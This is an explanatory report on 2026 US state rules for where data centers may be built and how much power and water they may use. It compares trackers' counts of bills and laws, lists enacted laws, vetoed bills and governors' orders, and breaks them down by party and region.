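# State rules on where US data centers may be built and how much power and water they may use, 2026

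## What are data center siting and resource-use rules, and who makes them?

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. States, counties and cities make most of the rules for US data centers. Siting rules determine where a company may build a data center, how far it must be from neighbors, and which approvals or studies the company needs first. Resource-use rules govern the electricity and water a data center uses, including who pays for the supply and what the operator must report.

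Siting and resource-use rules both multiplied in 2025 and 2026. According to September 2026 press accounts of a report by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, 30 state legislatures had acted on data center location, electricity use and water use. "Acted" can mean different things, depending on which public bodies have power over a data center and what form their decisions take.

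### Size, land and power

Data centers range from a closet of servers in an office to campuses of several buildings. Floor area is a poor guide to their demands, so legislators usually measure them by the rate at which they draw electricity, in megawatts (MW). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates 100 MW with the needs of about 80,000 US households. A constant draw of 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and an average household uses 10,566. But few data centers draw their full rated power all the time. The International Energy Agency assumes they average 55 percent of it, which would make a 100 MW data center equivalent to about 45,000 households.

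Industry analysts call a data center "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of space and a power draw above 100 MW. The South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that the term has no uniform definition, and state laws set their own thresholds. Among laws that protect other customers from data centers' costs, the thresholds range from 10 MW in South Dakota to 150 MW in Alabama, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). The same data center can therefore be a "large load", a customer big enough to fall under special rules, in one state but not in another.

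Large data centers need a lot of land. One campus proposed in DeKalb County, Georgia, would cover about 95 acres. In an extreme case, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted in spring 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre project. According to *Water & Data Centers*, a Water Foundation paper for water advocates and funders, developers have so far looked first for cheap land and energy, often with little thought for water.

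Grid access is harder to get than land. Most data centers buy power from the local utility (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026). New power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than the data center itself. The existing system has spare capacity for most hours of the year because planners size it for the few hours of highest demand, on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If a utility finds that it could not safely serve a new customer in those hours, it makes the customer wait. A developer can sometimes shorten the wait by accepting curtailment, which means cutting its use when the grid is short of power. It can also build its own power plant on the site, most often one that burns natural gas.

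A utility recovers the cost of new plants and lines through the rates it charges all its customers, so if it builds for a data center that later uses less power than promised, households may cover the difference. A big new customer can also lower rates, because it spreads the utility's fixed costs over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices generally fell between 2019 and 2025 in the states where data center demand grew most. Lawson and colleagues caution that this may not last. They list data centers among several apparent causes of the 2025 and 2026 price increases in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern grid region that includes northern Virginia.

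### Cooling

Computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity, and cooling typically uses another 40 percent. Nearly all of the electricity the computers use turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors.

In evaporative cooling, pumps spray water over surfaces inside a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator must keep replacing the evaporated water and flush out the minerals it leaves behind. Hydrologists call this loss consumptive use because the water does not return to the local supply. In closed-loop cooling, water or another fluid circulates through sealed pipes, picking up heat near the servers and releasing it elsewhere, with little fluid lost. A developer's promise of a "closed loop" does not settle how much water a project will use, because that depends on how the loop releases its heat. Fans and mechanical chillers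 need very little water but more electricity, while an evaporative tower still consumes water.

Sources disagree about how much electricity data centers save by using water for cooling. The Congressional Research Service quotes one equipment vendor's figure that water-cooled systems may need as little as half the power of air-cooled ones. The University of Georgia's *How Data Centers Impact Surface and Ground Waters* says most large modern data centers use evaporation because it is energy efficient. The Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) compared operating sites in several climates and found that design and daily management mattered more than the type of system. Some dry systems matched or beat evaporative ones on energy while using far less water. These measurements from working sites deserve more weight than a vendor's best case, but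 they show what a well-run dry system can do, and a badly designed one may still add load to the grid. Evaporative systems also need the most water on hot afternoons, when the grid is strained too.

The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100 MW US data center consumes about 530,000 gallons of water a day, averaged across cooling methods. About 190,000 of those gallons are used on site, and much of the rest evaporates at the power plants that supply the site. On-site water use is modest nationally but can be a large share of one town's supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 29 percent of the city's water, according to city figures.

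### Who decides what

In most states, separate bodies control a data center's land use, electricity, water and emissions, and a developer needs approval from all of them.

Local governments control land use through zoning. A county or city divides its territory into districts and lists the uses it allows in each. Where data centers are allowed "by right", a developer who meets the written standards gets approval without a vote. Where they are a conditional use, local officials judge each project after a hearing and can attach conditions or refuse. Local officials usually issue the building permits too. State legislatures have mostly left this arrangement alone. The North Dakota Legislature found that most siting proposals would preserve or expand local authority, and that few states have tried to dictate a zoning category for data centers.

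A state's utility commission regulates electric utilities and approves their prices and major investments. The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. According to *Powering Data Centers*, a guide by the law firm Pillsbury, a federal commission regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and utilities' duty to serve customers in their territories. A state commission generally has authority over utilities but not over data centers. North Dakota's commission, for example, has no authority to regulate data centers directly, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *State by State Data Center Regulation* (2025). It can influence them only through the terms on which utilities sell them power.

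Those terms are set out in a tariff, which here means a schedule of prices and contract conditions for a class of customers. A large-load tariff applies to customers whose power demand exceeds a set level. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes a trial-like approval procedure in which the utility files its case, opponents demand documents and bring witnesses, the commission rules, and the losing side can go to court. A commission can often approve such a tariff under its existing powers, so a state may impose strict terms on data centers without passing a new law.

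State environmental agencies issue the air pollution permits that a data center needs for large backup generators or its own gas plant, and the permits it needs to discharge wastewater into rivers. In much of this work, they administer federal laws such as the Clean Air Act. State law also governs who may take water from a river or aquifer. This control over data centers is mostly indirect, because public water systems supply about 97 percent of the water that US data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). In those cases, the water system, rather than the data center, must comply with the state's withdrawal rules. In many states, the water system must also serve customers in its area if it has the capacity.

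Legislatures have authority over all these bodies, since a statute can give a commission new duties, require a new permit or take a power away from counties. Governors have narrower powers, but they can direct agencies to use their existing ones, which is how New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for large data centers in July 2026. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) describes her order as a study period of up to a year for sites of 50 MW or more. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the state's utility commission and main grid operator, ordering a pause while they audited the projects seeking to connect.

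Michigan bills to halt new data centers until April 2027 show how widely these powers are divided. One bill would block local and environmental approvals, and another would stop the utility commission from approving power contracts and rates, S&P Global reported in July 2026. Either bill alone would leave the other approvals available. Federal orders to speed up data center construction do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in April 2026.

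### Home rule, preemption and moratoriums

How much a county or city may do on its own varies by state. Home rule is the power of a local government to make rules without specific permission from the legislature. Ohio's constitution has given municipalities this power since 1912, so they may write their own charters and run their own affairs as long as they do not conflict with state law (*Intergovernmental Relationships*, a chapter of a Cleveland State University textbook). Under the opposite principle, Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state has granted or that follow necessarily from such a grant. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all 50 states. Many of them apply it to townships or counties while giving cities home rule.

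The difference matters in practice in Virginia, a strict Dillon's Rule state. Its supreme court held in 1975 that Fairfax County had no power to freeze development applications. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded on similar grounds that it could not halt applications, so it took the slower course of ending by-right approval and making data centers a conditional use.

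The Mid-America Regional Council's *Local Government Authority* (2024) defines preemption as the use of state law to nullify a local rule or power. For example, a 2025 West Virginia statute forbids counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Projects that the state certifies need no local zoning approval or building permit, though they must still meet the state building code. Home rule does not protect local governments from a statute of this kind.

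A moratorium is a temporary halt to applications, permits or construction, usually while officials write rules. Bommarito adds that, legally, the halt must accompany an active planning process and respond to concerns the government has identified. Without an end date, it becomes a ban, which courts judge differently. According to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. The later size limit is an ordinary siting rule, not a moratorium.

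### Five forms of "state action"

News reports and trackers often count bills, laws, executive orders, utility tariffs and local ordinances together. A bill is a proposal, and most bills never become law. A bill is enacted when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it or lets it take effect unsigned, or when the legislature overrides a veto. A governor can issue an executive order without the legislature, and a successor can withdraw it. A tariff approved by a utility commission binds the utility and the customers it covers, without a vote by elected legislators. A local ordinance applies within one county, city or town.

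In New York, the legislature and the governor each acted on large data centers in mid-2026. On June 4, the legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers above 20 MW. The bill still needed the governor's signature to become law. On July 14, Governor Hochul instead signed her own order, which set the threshold at 50 MW and so left out some projects the bill covered, such as one of 30 MW.

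A count of states that have restricted data centers can quickly go wrong. In April 2026, MultiState described Maine as poised to become the first state to halt data center construction, but Governor Janet Mills then vetoed the bill. Maine could fairly be counted among states whose legislatures had acted, but not among those with a moratorium in force.

States have proposed far more data center rules than they have enacted. MultiState (2026) counted 267 data center bills before lawmakers in more than 40 states in 2025. Its April 2026 summary listed 27 states as "advancing" legislation on energy costs and reporting, and named three, California, Ohio and Utah, that had already enacted laws going beyond the federal government's voluntary pledge on the subject. The American Subcontractors Association's *Data Centers* (2026) is less clear about which measures became law. It reports that lawmakers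 in 15 states "have considered" moratoriums or other restrictions, and it cites "legislation in more than 30 states" on topics from water to labor standards.

Local decisions are separate from state ones and far more numerous. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers, as of August 2026. Bommarito had found at least 222 local moratoriums by April, also in 30 states, though some applied to solar farms or battery storage rather than data centers. This count of states includes any state where a town or county had adopted a moratorium, whatever the legislature had done.

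## What did Data Center Watch count, and does "30 states" mean 30 states with new laws?

Data Center Watch's count of 30 states includes states where bills were only introduced as well as states that passed laws. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the group found 30 statehouses had "introduced or adopted" measures on data center siting, electricity use or water consumption. On that wording, a state counts if one legislator filed a bill, even if the bill later died in committee. In a separate count from mid-June, only 16 states had enacted a data center law in 2026.

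### Data Center Watch and its second-quarter report

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It has tracked disputes over US data centers since 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), and in 2026 it began to cover Europe, Australia and South Africa. On its website, it calls itself a "boutique research firm" and describes its research as nonpartisan. It publishes a free newsletter on the political risks facing data center projects and sells quarterly reports. It offered the first-quarter report as either a 10-slide summary or a longer analysis with data on each project, according to its *Q1 2026* (2026).

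Data Center Watch does not explain in its free summaries how it finds projects and opposition groups, how long a project must stall before it counts as delayed, or whose estimate of a project's value it uses, so outsiders cannot check the totals without buying the detailed report. The firm sells reports on political risk, so it also benefits when the risk looks serious. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but they are one firm's estimates, and other researchers have not been able to reproduce them.

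For April through June 2026, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed. These were more than half of the large-scale projects it began tracking in that quarter. It also identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, all but Hawaii.

In the first quarter, at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed. The number of affected projects fell by 40 percent in the second quarter, and their value fell by almost half. The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* gives 20 projects worth $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025. Over the following year, the number of affected projects more than doubled, while their combined value dropped by about 30 percent. The average affected project was worth $4.9 billion in spring 2025 and $1.5 billion in spring 2026. Because a few very large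 campuses can greatly change the dollar total, the number of projects is a better guide to how far opposition has spread.

The count of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 one quarter later, according to Fortune (2026), and then rose by only ten. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, said in September that new groups were still emerging, which could be true if others had dissolved. But it is unusual for a movement to double in three months and then almost stop growing. Data Center Watch may have searched more widely in the first quarter of 2026.

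"Blocked or delayed" is also a broad category, covering both a developer who abandons a site and one who waits a few months for a hearing. The Tom's Hardware headline *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) leaves out "or delayed", which implies that opponents permanently stopped all of that construction. The 30-state figure is also missing part of its original wording.

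### From "introduced or adopted" to "adopted"

The figure has also circulated as 30 legislatures that "adopted" rules. TechSpot's wording is broader, and Data Center Watch's announcement of the report supports it. In that announcement, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Data Center Watch (2026) wrote that states "considered or adopted" measures through legislation, executive orders and regulatory directives. The announcement does not repeat the number 30, but it is the best public evidence of what was counted because it comes from the group that did the counting.

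The difference matters because a developer has to obey an adopted rule but not a bill. Lawmakers in at least 14 states proposed to halt data center construction in 2026, but none of those bills had become law by mid-June, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026), an analysis by the financial news service Debtwire. A count of states that "introduced or adopted" moratorium laws would have included all of those states, even though none had adopted one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, found that at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center tax subsidies in 2026 and that eight passed them, though only Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

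Counting bills and laws together makes some sense for Data Center Watch's purpose. A company choosing a site for a project that will take years wants to know where rules may tighten, and a bill with strong support is a warning even if it fails this year. The combined number is much less useful to someone who wants to know which rules apply now.

The ION Analytics count makes it very unlikely that 30 legislatures had adopted rules by the end of June. By June 14, 16 states had enacted at least one data center bill in 2026, and nine other legislatures were still in session. If all nine had enacted a law in the remaining two weeks, the total would have been 25. Governors could have added a few more by signing bills that had already passed, such as New York's, but reaching 30 would have required five more states. If only laws enacted in the second quarter count, the total is lower still, because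 four of the 16 states had enacted all of theirs by the end of March.

Even a looser definition of "adopted" gives fewer than 30 states. At least seven governors had taken executive action on data centers by mid-June, five of them in states outside the 16, for a total of 21. Including bills that passed the legislature without becoming law adds Vermont and New York, for a total of 23. Data Center Watch must have counted something else to reach 30. It may have included utility commission orders or laws from earlier years, but its wording suggests that it counted bills that had not passed.

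If bills count, though, 30 looks low, because ION Analytics found bills in 46 states. Data Center Watch may have left out bills that dealt only with taxes, or counted only bills introduced between April and June, when many sessions were ending. Data Center Watch has not published its list of states, which would settle the question.

### Other counts of bills and laws

Other trackers give very different totals for 2026, mostly because they search for different things. LexisNexis, whose State Net system tracks state legislation, counts bills with "data center" in the title or summary. By May 15 it had found nearly 300 in 39 states, ten of which had enacted at least one. ION Analytics' dates imply that at least 12 states had enacted a data center law by then. LexisNexis may have found fewer such states because its search can miss laws that regulate "large loads" without naming data centers in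 the title or summary. A month later, ION Analytics counted about 200 bills, fewer than LexisNexis, but in more states.

The table shows how the number of states depends on what a tracker counts.

| States | What puts a state on the list | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | It enacted a bill with "data center" in the title or summary | May 15, 2026 | LexisNexis |
| 16 | It enacted any data center bill in 2026 | June 14, 2026 | ION Analytics |
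| 30 | It "introduced or adopted" a measure on siting, electricity use or water | Second-quarter report, September 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot |
| 39 | A legislator introduced a bill with "data center" in the title or summary | May 15, 2026 | LexisNexis |
| 46 | A legislator filed any data center bill | June 14, 2026 | ION Analytics |

The number of bills is a poor guide to the number of states. Virginia's legislature alone considered 61 data center bills in its 2026 session, according to Latitude Media (2026).

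The largest bill total, 473, comes from *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), an analysis for Tech Policy Press. Bernard tracks bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. The total covers a longer period than the others because some legislatures sitting in 2026 began work at the start of 2025. It also includes 43 bills in Congress, which leaves about 430 in the states.

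By the end of July 2026, states had enacted or adopted 47 of these measures, some of them resolutions rather than laws. Bernard found that 16 imposed new regulations on data centers, nine cut back existing incentives, and 12 involved collecting data or ordering a study. Two, both from April 2025, increased incentives. Bernard was counting laws, so the match with ION Analytics' 16 states is a coincidence. Each state law belongs to one state, so the 16 new regulations cover at most 16 states, which is further evidence that 30 states had not adopted binding rules in this period.

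The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, has published counts of energy legislation alone. In slides from May 2026, NCSL's Alex McWard reported that states had considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on data centers' energy consumption so far that year. McWard mapped the states that had introduced or enacted such legislation but did not say how many there were. For all of 2025, NCSL had counted just over 70 pieces in 23 states, so the number at least doubled in less than half the time. These counts leave out bills that deal only with zoning, water or taxes, so they are not comparable with the broader totals.

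Other counts run later into the year or cover several years. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis that found at least 375 data center bills introduced in 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. About three-quarters of the 2026 bills would restrict data centers in some way.

The National Association of Counties (NACo) counted only bills that became law, and found 97 between 2024 and 2026 (*Data center legislation surges as states shift from incentives to oversight*, 2026). NACo describes the 2024 legislation as favorable to development, and it found that many of the laws change taxes, in most cases to attract data centers, so not all 97 are restrictions. Bernard also found a shift away from incentives in proposed bills. Bills to create or increase incentives made up 32 percent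 of an earlier set that Bernard reviewed in 2025, and 11 percent of the newer one.

Counts for 2025 also disagree. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy found more than 190 bills in the first 11 months, about nine times as many as in 2024, and more than two dozen enacted laws. The law firm McGuireWoods' client alert *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports more than 200 bills "across all 50 states" and over 40 laws. MultiState, which tracks bills itself, put the number of states at more than 40, and its figure is safer to use.

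### Thirty laws, thirty statehouses

The number 30 has different meanings in several of these counts. ION Analytics found that 16 states had enacted 30 distinct laws on data centers by June 14, including nine in Virginia. Data Center Watch counted 30 statehouses, some of which had enacted nothing. A reader who sees both numbers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that 30 states had each passed a law.

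Other organizations had reported a "30 states" figure before Data Center Watch's September count of 30 statehouses. LexisNexis had found data center bills in 30 states by early February 2026. *State Regulation of Data Centers in 2026* (2026), an alert from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, referred to more than 300 bills in 30 states' legislatures in the first six weeks of the year. MultiState put the same number of bills in "more than 30" states. Data Center Watch used the 300-bill figure in its own first-quarter summary, but nothing shows that its September count came from the same tally. The February figures all counted filed bills, whether or not they passed.

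Data Center Watch's 30-state figure is good evidence that most state governments were considering data center siting, electricity and water issues by mid-2026. It may even understate how many were, since legislators filed bills in 46 states. It doesn't show how many states have binding rules or how strict those rules are.

For enacted laws, ION Analytics' June list of 16 states is a better starting point because it gives bill numbers that readers can look up. Indiana, Maine and Oregon are on the list only for laws on tax incentives. The other 13 states enacted laws on other subjects, mainly electricity costs, grid planning and water. More than 13 states have rules in force, however, because the list excludes states that acted only in earlier years, such as Minnesota and Texas, which both passed laws on large electricity users in 2025. It also omits some other laws, including a 2026 Delaware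 law, noted by NACo, that bars counties from signing nondisclosure agreements that would keep information about large data center projects from the public.

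## Which states have enacted rules?

At least 20 states enacted laws in 2025 or 2026 on where companies may build data centers or how those centers use electricity and water. This list is a reconstruction from public records, and it has ten fewer states than Data Center Watch's list of 30. Five more states might belong on it, but the evidence for three of them is thin, and the laws in the other two mostly concern taxes.

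### How a state gets on the list

The list includes every state where a bill on data center location, electricity or water became law in 2025 or 2026. Laws on large electricity customers in general count if they cover data centers. Laws that make building easier also count, because they are still rules about location, as do laws that only require reports or a study. Inclusion therefore does not show how strict a state is.

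Thirteen of the 20 states come from ION Analytics' mid-June count, excluding three that it listed only for tax laws. Minnesota, Oregon and Texas qualify because of 2025 laws included in NCSL's slides on data centers' electricity use. Two other surveys cover bills that ION Analytics does not mention: *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers* by the Western States Water Council (an organization of western state governments) and a policy page by the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators.

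The remaining four states are Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and California, whose governors all signed new laws after mid-June.

Pennsylvania's budget, which Governor Josh Shapiro signed in July, now requires data centers to report their water and power use to the state every year, according to the trade publication ESG Dive (2026). Aton (2026), in *Pennsylvania budget demands details on data centers*, reported that lawmakers left out more aggressive requirements. Environmental advocates called the change positive but not especially impactful, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks*.

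New Jersey has enacted two laws. In July, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law to make large data centers pay their share of energy costs (New Jersey Governor's Office). It applies to customers that request 100 MW or more (New Jersey Legislature). On August 27, she signed a second law, which requires twice-yearly reports on water and energy use (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026).

Delaware enacted its laws as a package, which Governor Matt Meyer signed on August 26, according to the Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). Delaware Public Media's *Bills to regulate large load energy users, like data centers* (2026) describes HB 233 as the state's framework for large energy users and HB 445 as a "bring your own generation" bill.

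The latest laws listed here are seven California bills on electricity, water, workforce and land use, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 21 (Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026)). LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) describes the signing as a pivot from his earlier vetoes. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, in October 2025 he signed only SB 57, which orders a study of data centers' effect on electricity costs, and vetoed a companion bill on water.

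The table gives the main qualifying laws in each state.

| State | Bill | Date | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | SB 270 | April 2026 | Power costs of data centers of 150 MW or more | ION Analytics |
| Arizona | HB 2756 | June 4, 2026 | Reports on large power users and their grid costs | ION Analytics |
| California | SB 57 | October 11, 2025 | Study of electricity costs | Hanson Bridgett |
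| | AB 1577, 2383, 2469, 2619; SB 886, 887, 1168 | September 21, 2026 | Grid costs, water supply and environmental review | Xinhua |
| Delaware | HB 233, HB 445 | August 26, 2026 | Electricity rates and power supply for large users | Delaware Public Media; Delaware Governor's Office |
| Florida | SB 484 | May 2026 | Power costs, water permits and local control of siting | ION Analytics |
| Idaho | HB 895, HB 911 | April 2026 | Cooling water; power contracts for large loads | ION Analytics |
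| Maryland | SB 937 | 2025 | Electricity rates for large loads | NCSL |
| | HB 1532/SB 841 | 2026 | Fee per megawatt to fund energy assistance | National Caucus of Environmental Legislators |
| Minnesota | HF 16 | 2025 | Grid costs and water permits | National Caucus of Environmental Legislators |
| Nebraska | LB 1010 | April 14, 2026 | Grid connections; power and water reports | Western States Water Council |
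| New Jersey | A796/S731 | July 2026 | Electricity rates for large data centers | New Jersey Governor's Office |
| | S3379/A4096 | August 27, 2026 | Water and energy reports | New Jersey State Policy Lab |
| Oklahoma | HB 2992 | May 11, 2026 | Separate electricity rates for large loads | ION Analytics |
| | SB 259 | By June 2026 | Groundwater used for cooling | Western States Water Council |
| Oregon | HB 3546 | 2025 | Separate electricity rates for data centers | Western States Water Council |
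| Pennsylvania | HB 1924, in the state budget | July 2026 | Annual power and water reports | ESG Dive |
| South Dakota | SB 135, HB 1038 | March 2026 | Power costs; local control of siting | ION Analytics |
| Tennessee | HB 1847 | May 2026 | Cost of utility infrastructure | North Dakota Legislature |
| Texas | SB 6 | 2025 | Grid connections and curtailment | NCSL |
| Utah | SB 132 | 2025 | Electricity terms for large loads | NCSL |
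| | HB 76 | March 2026 | Water reports and notice before local approval | Western States Water Council |
| Virginia | SB 253/HB 1393, HB 284/SB 371 | By June 2026 | Power costs; voluntary curtailment | ION Analytics |
| | HB 153/SB 94, HB 496/SB 553 | By June 2026 | Site assessments; water reports | ION Analytics |
| Washington | SB 5982 | March 2026 | Clean-energy deadlines for large data centers | ION Analytics |
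| West Virginia | HB 2014 | 2025 | State program for data centers and private grids | NCSL |
| | HB 4983, HB 5381 | March 2026 | Certification of sites; grid planning | ION Analytics |

### Five possible additions

Trackers report laws in South Carolina, Indiana and Ohio that would probably qualify, but they don't give bill numbers. MultiState reports that South Carolina enacted a law in 2025 on negotiating data centers' electricity rates. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data Centers and Their Energy Use* says Indiana set up favorable zoning and fast-track permitting the same year. In April 2026, MultiState singled out Ohio and two other states for enacting laws on energy costs.

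Iowa and Kansas are doubtful cases for a different reason. Iowa's 2025 law on data center tax exemptions also requires data centers to report how much electricity and backup fuel they buy. Kansas's SB 98 grants a 20-year sales tax exemption to developers who agree to conserve water and pay full utility rates. Developers who don't want the exemption can ignore those conditions, so SB 98 is more of an incentive than a rule.

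With all five, the list would reach 25. It could also be missing general utility laws that apply to data centers without naming them.

### Why tax laws do not count

Nebraska's LB 901 ended the state's tax exemptions for data centers, and Washington's SB 6231 ended one for replacement server equipment. These laws raise the cost of data centers but don't restrict where companies may build them or how much power or water they may use.

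Taxes on electricity are harder to classify because they could lead an operator to use less power but set no terms for supplying it. Utah's HB 507 lets counties tax the energy that some data centers use, and Virginia enacted what McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* calls a first-of-its-kind electricity use tax on data centers. Leaving these laws out does not change the number of states, because Nebraska, Washington, Utah and Virginia all qualify through other laws.

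Excluding tax laws matters more for other states. Maine's only enacted data center law of 2026, LD 713, bars new data centers from a state tax incentive program. Arkansas and Kentucky extended or increased sales tax exemptions in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, and NCSL adds that Massachusetts adopted a new incentive. If tax laws counted, Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Kansas, Maine and Massachusetts would join the 20 states, for a total of 27. That is much closer to 30, but the list would mix states trying to attract data centers with states trying to make them pay more. It would also go beyond the subjects Data Center Watch asked about, which were siting, electricity and water.

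At least 38 states offer data centers a dedicated tax incentive, and lawmakers in at least 28 of those states proposed changing it in 2026, according to the North Dakota Legislature.

### Bills that failed

Many of the strictest proposals never became law. The table lists some of the most notable, including four that passed the legislature but were vetoed.

| State | Bill | What it would have done | Outcome |
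|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | LD 307 | Pause permits for data centers above 20 MW | Veto, April 2026; override failed |
| Vermont | H.727 | Require state land-use review and water-saving cooling | Veto, 2026; override failed |
| California | AB 93 | Require reports on water use | Veto, 2025 |
| New Jersey | SB 4293 | Require reports on energy and water use | Veto, 2025 |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's data center standards | Encourage developers to meet energy and environmental standards | Passed the House; no Senate action |
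| Washington | HB 2515 | Make data centers pay upfront for grid expansion and use only clean power by 2045 | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
| Arizona | HB 2467, HB 2820 | Cap the water used for cooling | Did not leave committee |
| Colorado | SB 102 | Require water reports and environmental studies | Died in committee |
| Kansas | SB 531 | Ban new data centers of 10 MW or more in counties with a recent drought emergency | Died in committee |
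| Oklahoma | SB 1488 | Pause construction of data centers of 100 MW or more | No floor vote |
| South Dakota | HB 1301 | Pause construction of data centers of 20 MW or more | No floor vote |

Vermont's H.727 belongs with the siting proposals. *Thirst for Data*, a University of Colorado survey of water bills by Anderson and Stellato, quotes provisions that set conditions for getting a permit, and the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators describes H.727 as a land-use review bill. ION Analytics instead groups it with Maine's bill as one of the two that came closest to a moratorium. Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.727, saying Vermont's existing rules already dealt with the state's concerns.

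Caps and bans have fared worse than reporting requirements. Critics of the Arizona caps argued that a fixed limit on cooling water ignored the state's extreme summer heat, according to the Western States Water Council. Oklahoma lawmakers rejected a bill to refuse groundwater permits to any site using open-air evaporative cooling, but they passed SB 259, which treats groundwater cooling as waste unless the data center uses a low-consumption system.

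California and New Jersey both enacted reporting requirements in 2026, a year after their governors vetoed similar bills. Other proposals, including Illinois's POWER Act, were still pending in mid-June.

### States that acted only by order

New York, New Mexico, Wyoming and Maine have executive orders on data centers but no law that meets the test. New York's order pauses some state permits. Governor Kathy Hochul chose an order because it was faster, her staff told Axios (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). In mid-July, she was still considering the legislature's moratorium bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*.

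The other three orders are milder. New Mexico's order creates a council to manage grid reliability and protect other customers from the cost of data center expansion. Wyoming's gives state agencies eight principles to follow on subjects such as water and grid protection. Maine's sets up a 15-person advisory council, whose recommendations are due in January 2027.

The governors of Illinois and Ohio also issued orders in 2026, but these only suspended new tax incentives. The list excludes them for the same reason it excludes tax laws.

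An order can be stricter than a state's law, as Pennsylvania shows. The law in the July budget requires little more than annual reports. On August 18, Shapiro signed an executive order that applies to projects above 25 MW and makes developers pay for the power plants and lines they need, according to McGuireWoods. The order also withholds state permits until a project has its local approvals. Shapiro had first proposed voluntary standards, and he turned to an order after the Republican-controlled Senate declined to act on a bill the House had passed (Columbia Gorge News (2026)). The legislature may return to the subject. Democrats who flipped seats in the November 2026 election plan to make data center regulation a priority in 2027, according to Rizzo (2026), in *What's next for PA data centers after Dem victories?*

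Utility commissions' large-load tariffs don't count here either, because they are not enacted laws.

### Party, region and subject

Republicans control the legislature in 11 of the 20 states that have enacted rules, counting Nebraska's officially nonpartisan one. Democrats control seven, and in Minnesota and Pennsylvania neither party controlled both chambers when the laws passed. Republicans also control more legislatures nationally, so their larger share does not mean they are more willing to regulate data centers.

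Of the 13 states that had enacted a qualifying law in 2026 by mid-June, ten had Republican legislatures. Delaware, New Jersey and California, all with Democratic legislatures, were still in session and acted later, so a count that stopped in June would show a larger Republican share than one made in September.

The Center on Global Energy Policy found that Republican-controlled legislatures passed almost all of the 2025 laws to attract data centers, while Democratic ones had more bills on environmental risks. States under both parties passed laws to protect other customers from higher electricity costs.

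The partisan difference in water proposals doesn't appear in enacted laws. Five of the 11 Republican-led states on the list have a water law (Florida, Idaho, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Utah), as do three of the seven Democratic-led states (California, New Jersey and Virginia). Location laws don't follow party lines either. West Virginia's Republican legislature took authority over data centers away from local governments, while Republican legislatures in Florida and South Dakota protected local authority.

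The list includes nine of the 16 states in the Census Bureau's South region, six of 13 in the West, three of 12 in the Midwest and two of nine in the Northeast. No New England state is on it, though the legislatures of Maine and Vermont passed bills that their governors vetoed. The Midwest count may be too low, since four of the five possible additions are there.

Virginia, Texas and California, which together have almost a third of the country's data centers, have all enacted rules. Delaware and South Dakota have too, but they have far fewer data centers, so their laws are mostly preparation for future ones. In Delaware's debate, Senator Stephanie Hansen argued that the rules were urgent because more data centers were opening nationwide, while Senator Jack Walsh wanted to wait (Delaware Public Media).

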